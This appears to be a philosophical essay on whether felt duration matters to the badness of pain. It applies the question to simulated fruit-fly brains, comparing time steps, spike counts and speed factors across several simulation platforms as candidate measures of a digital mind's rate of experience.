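Lee thinks experience comes in atoms. When a person hears one note before another, she has a single experience that represents both notes and their order, rather than an experience of the first note followed by an experience of the second. His main reason is that the brain has to turn signals spread over time into a representation that is available all at once, and he thinks this representation produces the experience. The atoms may last for some time and may overlap, so the view doesn't require discrete frames.

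On this view, a five-minute pain is just a series of atoms. If Quickly and Slowly both have five minutes of equally intense pain, every moment of one pain has an exact match in the other. Slowly may have more thoughts in that time, and the pain may seem longer to Slowly in retrospect, but these are facts about other mental states, not differences between the pains.

Lee also doesn't think that felt length could be the amount of information in experience. Hearing separates events much more finely than sight does, but time doesn't pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing one's eyes removes a great deal of information but doesn't make time speed up. The brain may use the flow of information to estimate how long something lasted, as a traveller might estimate distance by counting the villages she passes, but that wouldn't make the amount of information the same thing as felt length.

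A popular argument for subjective time assumes the kind of felt length that Lee denies. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) starts from the premise that two experiences have the same value if what it is like to have them is the same. Ten minutes of pain while time seems to pass twice as fast would then be no worse than five minutes at the ordinary rate. But the premise applies only if there is something it is like to have the whole ten minutes, beyond what each moment is like.

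Lee then points out that an ordinary person's five-minute and fifteen-minute pains also match moment by moment, if moment t of the shorter is paired with moment 3t of the longer. Mogensen uses such a match to show that indistinguishable pains can differ in badness, since the longer one is obviously worse. Lee thinks clock duration is not part of what an experience is like, so he concludes that the two pains do not differ intrinsically as experiences. Our preference for the shorter one then seems to have no basis in how the pains feel.

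Lee admits that this is hard to believe. If a doctor promised to make a painful operation seem short afterwards, few patients would find the operation less bad. Some pains are also so disorienting that they leave no impression of their length. Lee holds his view despite these problems and leaves open how to measure the amount of a pain. He notes that the difficulty affects nearly every moral theory, since almost all of them give some weight to quantities of pleasure and pain. Mogensen can avoid Lee's conclusion only if a pain's badness can depend on how long it lasts even though the sufferer does not feel its length.

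### What each side has to accept

If pain is measured by clock time, two lives can be the same from the inside, with the same thoughts and complaints in the same order, yet one can contain 700,000 times as much pain as the other. Anyone who measures pain this way also has to choose Kalish's half-second of agony over the ordinary second.

Someone who measures pain by subjective time has to accept that what matters is how much of some process takes place, and that how long a feeling lasts by the clock doesn't matter in itself. She has to say what that process is and how to count it in a mind whose pain never changes. She also has to either find a better theory of felt duration than the two Mogensen discusses or agree with Kalish that the speed of some thoughts matters.

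Mogensen's challenge is stronger for animals than for uploads. A flycatcher is given extra weight because its vision is evidence of faster felt time, but neither theory explains why this would make its pain worse. The argument about Simone does not have to rely on felt duration, only on the premise that the same process contains the same amount of pain at any speed. Mogensen has shown that two arguments for that premise fail, but not that the premise is false.

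He gives a 10 to 30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, compared with Schukraft's 70%, and says that his view is not very stable. With Schukraft's 55% chance that flicker fusion frequency tracks a real difference unchanged, the chance that it is a rough guide to a morally relevant rate falls from 39% to between 5.5 and 16.5%, and the honeybee's multiplier falls from about 1.9 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

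An upload's multiplier falls by a larger factor but stays large. At a speed factor of 1,000, a 10% chance that subjective time is the right measure lowers the expected multiplier from 1,000 to 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101. This average uses an hour of human pain as the unit. If the unit is instead an hour of the upload's pain, the human hour is worth 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9, and the upload counts only about 1.1 times as much as the human. The human hour is the better unit because its badness is the same under both theories.

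## The simulated fly brain: which step counts as a moment

Nobody can run Simone's simulated lives, but several groups now simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly, at speeds from about 1/300 to about 80 times that of the living fly. Most of these programs advance in countable steps. If one step were an experiential moment, a researcher could read the fly's rate of experience off the program's code. Nobody has shown that the simulated fly is conscious, but it gives researchers a real program on which to test the idea.

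### A network that responds to sugar

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It works like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts again. Two equations describe this, with time in milliseconds:

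dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input still acting on it. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 mV to the target neuron's g after a delay of 1.8 ms, or subtracts 0.275 mV if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV and can't fire again for 2.2 ms. With these constants, about 160 synapses have to deliver a signal at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

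Shiu and colleagues took every constant except the 0.275 mV from earlier research. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis fired, as it does in a real fly. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. Of the 164 predictions that they could check, 91% were right. Without the light experiment, in which most types of neuron did not trigger extension, 84% were right.

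The model omits the shapes of neurons, the electrical connections between them, and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. It treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. Its neurons never fire unless the model is stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire without a stimulus. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a genuine whole-brain model with highly simplified neurons. If feeling good or bad depends on the slower chemical signals, the model lacks the part of the fly that matters most for welfare.

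### From five minutes to twelve milliseconds

Shiu and colleagues ran the model in Brian 2, a neuron simulator, which took about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, moved a later version with about 140,000 neurons onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning their design imitates some features of a brain. Each has many small processors that have their own memory and send messages only when a neuron fires. For comparison, Wang and Theilman's team also timed the sugar experiment in Brian 2 and another simulator, STACS, on conventional processors.

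In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a 166,700-neuron model of a male fly's brain and nerve cord on a single reconfigurable chip. The model received images of handwritten digits as visual input, and the chip took 86.83 ms on average to simulate 100 ms of neural activity.

| Version | Time step | Clock time per simulated second | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one processor thread | 0.1 ms | 5 minutes | 0.003 |
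| Brian 2, later timing | 0.1 ms | 4.4 s | 0.23 |
| STACS, eight processes | 0.1 ms | 2.7 s | 0.38 |
| One reconfigurable chip (male fly) | 0.1 ms | 0.87 s | 1.15 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.1 ms | 0.054 s | 18.6 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | 1 ms | 0.012 s | 81 |

Graphics processors are less well suited to the task. According to Wang and colleagues, they work best on dense, regular networks, while a fly's wiring is sparse and irregular. They can handle very large networks if a rule generates the connections as the program runs. Ye lists a model of macaque cortex with 4.13 million neurons on one graphics card. But no simple rule generates a measured connectome, so the computer has to store every connection.

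The speed also depends on how active the simulated brain is. In the sugar experiment, only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the Loihi chips needed 5.8 seconds per simulated second at the 0.1 ms step, about 108 times as long as in the sugar experiment.

### Adding a body

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues connected a network of 172,433 neurons to a simulated fly's body and kept the constants of the sugar model. Odours and approaching objects set the firing of the sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg neurons moved the legs. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. After the researchers randomly rewired the network, the fly reached 18%.

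That result is probably less like a fly's behaviour than it looks. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the set-up and found that the navigation came from a hand-written steering rule. The network contributed a single number that set how attractive the odour was. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations of a female and a male fly, the wiring alone extended the proboscis to sugar and made a leg resist a push. It never held the body upright, and the fly tipped over when it had to walk on six legs. Engineered controllers had to supply the coordination, so even a simulated fly that walks well is weak evidence that its network has a fly's abilities, let alone a fly's experiences.

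### Halving the time step

A computer can't follow a voltage continuously, so it usually advances the equations in small slices of simulated time. The simplest method assumes that the voltage changes at a constant rate during each slice:

new v = v + (step / 20) × (g − (v − v_rest))

Suppose a neuron is 5 mV above its resting level and receives no input. The table shows its voltage 20 ms later under this method.

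| Time step | Updates in 20 ms | Updates per simulated second | Voltage above rest after 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 1,000 | 1.792 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 10,000 | 1.835 mV |
| 0.05 ms | 400 | 20,000 | 1.837 mV |
| Exact solution | None | None | 1.839 mV |

Shortening the time step from 0.1 to 0.05 ms doubles the number of updates and changes the voltage by about 0.002 mV, when the neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. If every update were a moment of experience and humans had 10 moments a second, a fly simulated in real time would have r = 1,000 with the longer step and r = 2,000 with the shorter one, so making the voltages slightly more accurate would double the fly's suffering.

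One could define the moment as the longest step that still gives the right activity, but somebody would have to decide how much error is acceptable. With a 1 ms step, Wang and colleagues had to round both the 1.8 ms delay and the 2.2 ms rest after firing to 2 ms, and the average firing rates still broadly matched those of the original. A second would then have 1,000 moments if only average rates matter, and many more if the timing of each spike matters.

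Tiny differences add up and change the timing of spikes. Ye compressed the numbers that describe each neuron, rounding some of them. Over 20 simulated seconds, only 42% of spikes exactly matched the uncompressed version. But the activity of the whole population had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the original, and none of the chip's 10,000 answers about handwritten digits changed. So "the same activity" has to mean the same overall pattern, and nobody knows whether that is enough for the same experience.

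The embodied fly also has a much slower step. Minnick and colleagues let the brain and body exchange signals every 50 ms of simulated time, or 20 times a simulated second, so the fly's eyes can't properly register flicker above 10 Hz. Dividing 10 Hz by the human 60 Hz gives r = 0.17, although the fly's neurons update 10,000 times a simulated second.

### Counting spikes

A program can also do without a common step. Between incoming signals, the two equations have an exact solution. If v₀ and g₀ are a neuron's values just after a signal has arrived, then t milliseconds later

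v − v_rest = (v₀ − v_rest) × e^(−t/20) + (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

An event-driven simulation uses a formula like this to jump to the next signal. It also has to check whether the neuron reached its threshold in the meantime, because a signal's effect on the voltage peaks about 9 ms after the signal arrives. One neuron might update a thousand times in a simulated second and its neighbour not at all. The Loihi chips are only partly event-driven, since they send messages only when neurons fire but update every neuron at every step.

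Without a common step, the obvious choice is to count each spike as a moment. In the sugar experiment, about 400 neurons fired at an average of 30 Hz, which makes about 12,000 spikes per simulated second. If every neuron fired at 40 Hz, there would be 5.5 million. Without stimulation the model produces no spikes, so the simulated fly would have no moments. If each update counted as a moment instead, a program that updates every 0.1 ms would give the unstimulated fly 10,000 a second.

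Spikes are still a better candidate than time steps, because they are part of the model and not just of the program that runs it. Muñoz Arias reports that a new solver reproduced the output of Brian 2 spike for spike. But a spike count measures total activity, which rises with the size of the brain. Two identical fly brains side by side would fire twice as many spikes as one, though neither would be running faster.

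Counting the signals that spikes deliver is worse, because the count depends on how the program stores synapses. The fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, but one neuron often connects to another through several of them. The version on the Loihi chips merges these into a single connection with their combined strength, which leaves about 15 million connections. The neurons then receive the same input from less than a third as many signals.

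### One processor or many

At a 0.1 ms step, a single processor that updates 138,000 neurons one after another performs about 1.4 billion updates per simulated second. The 12 Loihi chips divide the same work among 1,440 processing cores. Ye's chip updates 42 neurons at a time, so it needs about 3,970 rounds for each step. If a moment were whatever the hardware does at one time, the number of moments would depend on the hardware.

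In Ye's design, the order in which signals arrive could change the results, because the chip rounds and caps a neuron's values after each signal. Suppose a value can't go above 10 and currently stands at 8. Adding 5 and then subtracting 4 gives 6, since the cap cuts 13 to 10. Subtracting 4 first and then adding 5 gives 9. Parallel units finish their work in varying order, so before delivering spikes, the chip sorts them by the ID number of the neuron that fired, which makes the results the same whichever unit finishes first.

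A spike takes 1.8 ms to reach its target, so Wang and colleagues let each of the eight processes in STACS run alone for 1 ms of simulated time before exchanging spikes with the others. One process can therefore be several steps ahead of another, and the computer may never hold the state of the whole brain at a single simulated instant. If so, no state of the computer would correspond to a moment that contains everything the fly experiences at one time.

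Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but can't use the same methods to do it. Somebody who thinks consciousness depends on the method could therefore deny that the two versions of the fly have the same experience, but she still couldn't tell from this how many moments either version has.

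The table lists the candidates for one simulated second.

| What counts as a moment | Moments per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Exchange between brain and body | 20 |
| Time step of 1 ms | 1,000 |
| Time step of 0.1 ms | 10,000 |
| Spike, while tasting sugar | 12,000 |
| Time step of 0.05 ms | 20,000 |
| Spike, with all neurons at 40 Hz | 5.5 million |
| Round of 42 neurons on one chip | 40 million |
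| Update of one neuron | 1.4 billion |

The highest count is about 70 million times the lowest. Some researchers have used the number of basic operations to estimate how many digital minds there could be. Shiller notes that this avoids having to decide which computations belong to which individual but requires knowing what different numbers mean, and nobody knows that for the fly.

### Why the speed factor holds up better

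The speed factor depends only on simulated time and clock time, not on how the program divides up its work. Suppose one computer simulates a second in 10,000 steps, a computer twice as fast simulates it in 20,000 steps, and both take two seconds. The fly's neurons fire at the same times on the wall clock in both runs. Both runs have a speed factor of 0.5, although the second computer performs twice as many steps per clock second.

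The Loihi timings show how far the two measures can diverge. Lengthening the step from 0.1 to 1 ms cut the clock time per simulated second from 53.76 to 12.40 ms:

0.1 ms step: 10,000 / 0.05376 ≈ 186,000 steps per clock second, speed factor 18.6

1 ms step: 1,000 / 0.0124 ≈ 81,000 steps per clock second, speed factor 81

The second run is 4.3 times as fast as the first when measured by the speed factor, but less than half as fast when measured by the number of steps. The simulated fly tastes its sugar and moves its proboscis 4.3 times sooner in the second run, so if either measure tracks the fly's subjective rate of experience, it is the speed factor.

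The speed factor also gives the right ratio for patterns in the brain's activity, as it would for the alpha cycles and line-offset windows counted in people. In Muñoz Arias's simulations with sensory feedback, the fly's front legs alternated about nine times per simulated second. Any program that solves the equations accurately should produce the same rate, whatever its time step, so a program running at ten times real time should produce about 90 cycles per clock second.

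### What the speed factor still assumes

The speed factor compares the simulated fly with a living fly, not with a human. To get r, one has to multiply it by the living fly's own rate:

r of the simulated fly = speed factor × r of a living fly

If a living fly had r = 3, a simulation with a speed factor of 18.6 would have r ≈ 56. If a fly's experience runs at the human pace, the simulation would have r = 18.6. The speed factor alone is enough for an upload of a human brain, because a living human has r = 1. For the fly, we also need the living animal's r, which is subject to all the doubts about flicker thresholds and the speed of senses.

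The amount of time a simulated step represents also depends on something outside the program. The program uses only the ratio of the 0.1 ms step to the 20 ms time constant, which is 0.005. If we relabel the model so that every time constant is ten times longer, the step is 1 ms, and the sugar neurons fire at 15 Hz instead of 150, the computer performs the same arithmetic. But the same 10,000 steps now represent ten seconds of a slower fly's life instead of one, and the speed factor is ten times higher. We can reject the second description because real flies' neurons take roughly 20 ms to lose most of their charge, not 200. An AI system that doesn't imitate any brain has no original to compare it with, so it may have no speed factor.

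Even for the fly, the match between simulated and biological time is somewhat uncertain. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it may reproduce precise dynamics poorly. If a real fly's brain went through the same activity in half the time, a simulation that seems to run in real time would be running at half speed.

The speed factor is also an average. An all-white image makes more of the male fly's neurons fire, and Ye's chip then takes 108 ms instead of 87 ms to simulate 100 ms. The simulation therefore runs about 20% slower when the fly looks at something bright. The neurons all slow down together, so nothing inside the simulation reveals the change. If a strong pain made many neurons fire, it would also slow the run, and measuring the fly's pain per clock hour would require measuring the speed during the pain.

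The speed factor matters for welfare only if the same computation contains the same amount of experience at any speed. The argument about sped-up uploads relies on this premise, but Mogensen replies that a description without timing may leave out something important.

### A computation paused for 1,000 years

Campero and colleagues discuss several ways in which physical time might matter after all. They quote Shiller, who asks what happens if somebody pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, and whether a system whose clock ticked once every 1,000 years would have an experience only now and then.

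The simulated fly brain's whole state at any step consists of a few numbers for each neuron and a list of the spikes that have been sent but have not yet arrived. An engineer could save this state while the fly was tasting sugar and load it 1,000 years later. The proboscis would then move exactly as it would have without the pause.

It is more plausible that the subject feels nothing during the pause, as with a headache paused for a year. The engineer then has to leave the pause out when calculating the speed factor. Including it would give a factor of about 0.00000000003 for a one-second run.

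Ordinary simulations contain pauses too, only shorter ones. The original fly model took 30 ms of clock time for each 0.1 ms step, and for most of that time any one neuron was waiting for the processor to reach it. There would also be pauses if Ye's chip were connected to a camera and run in real time. It would finish each 100 ms of simulated time in about 87 ms, then wait 13 ms for the next images. If the fly is conscious only while the chip is working, it is conscious 87% of the time, and during that time its life runs 1.15 times as fast as a real fly's. The waits make no difference to the amount of subjective time, because 87 × 1.15 = 100, but measured by clock time the fly's pain is 13% smaller if the waits don't count.

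A computer can also use the waiting time to run something else. Campero and colleagues ask whether two experiences would merge if a machine alternated between the steps of two computations. Suppose a processor alternates between computing one step for a fly that tastes sugar and one step for a fly that smells a repellent odour. The programs exchange no data, so each fly's neurons fire exactly as they would if it were simulated alone. Each program takes twice as long, which halves its speed factor but gives no reason to think that the flies share a mind. Someone who ties experience to the hardware would find it harder to argue that the two experiences are separate.

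### Timing as part of the computation

Algorithms, like Turing machines, usually leave out timing, but Campero and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing the correct timing is part of the task. A car's brake controller that works out the right pressure two seconds late has failed at its task.

The same applies to a fly that has to escape from a hand. If a robot used the Brian 2 version of the model, which takes 4.4 seconds to simulate one second, the hand would land long before the legs moved. If the hand is part of the simulation, it slows down along with the fly, and the fly escapes in time. The escape depends on timing relative to the fly's surroundings, and a program that simulates both can get that right at any speed.

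This weakens the case for the speed factor only when a mind interacts with a world that doesn't speed up with it, as an upload does when it talks to people. Campero and colleagues think that requiring correct timing violates the letter of the view that consciousness depends on computation, but not its spirit.

It is hard to deny that time plays some role. They also mention an algorithm written out on a wall, with each state next to the one before. The wall preserves the order of the steps in space, but most people wouldn't think it computes anything, let alone feels pain. Accepting that time plays a role doesn't commit us to thinking a slower run contains more pain, since the steps of both runs take place in time.

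### The time grain in integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers a different way to determine how long a moment lasts. It ties consciousness to the causal effects that the parts of a physical system have on one another, which it measures with a quantity called Φ (phi). According to the theory, a system is conscious only at the scale of space and time where Φ is greatest. In a brain, that might be the scale of neurons over tens or hundreds of milliseconds instead of molecules over microseconds.

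On this view a moment has a physical length, which a programmer can't change by choosing a smaller time step. Finding it for the simulated fly would require examining the chips, not the equations. The fly would probably have no moments, because two systems can do the same thing and have very different Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small networks that count to eight and pass through the same sequence of states. Because their parts are connected differently, one has a high Φ, another has a lower one, and the third splits into separate pieces. They explain that a conventional computer has a low Φ whatever program it runs, since all the causes pass through components such as a serial processor. If so, the fly's rate of experience would be zero whether its speed factor was 0.003 or 81.

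The 12 Loihi chips would probably not satisfy the theory either. Each of their cores handles about 100 neurons, so the physical connections between their parts don't match those between the fly's neurons. An engineer would have to build a device with one component for each neuron and one wire for each connection. If every component then ran a thousand times faster, effects would follow causes a thousand times faster, and the scale with the greatest Φ would presumably shrink from, say, 100 ms to 0.1 ms. The device would then have a thousand times as many moments per clock second, which agrees with the speed factor.
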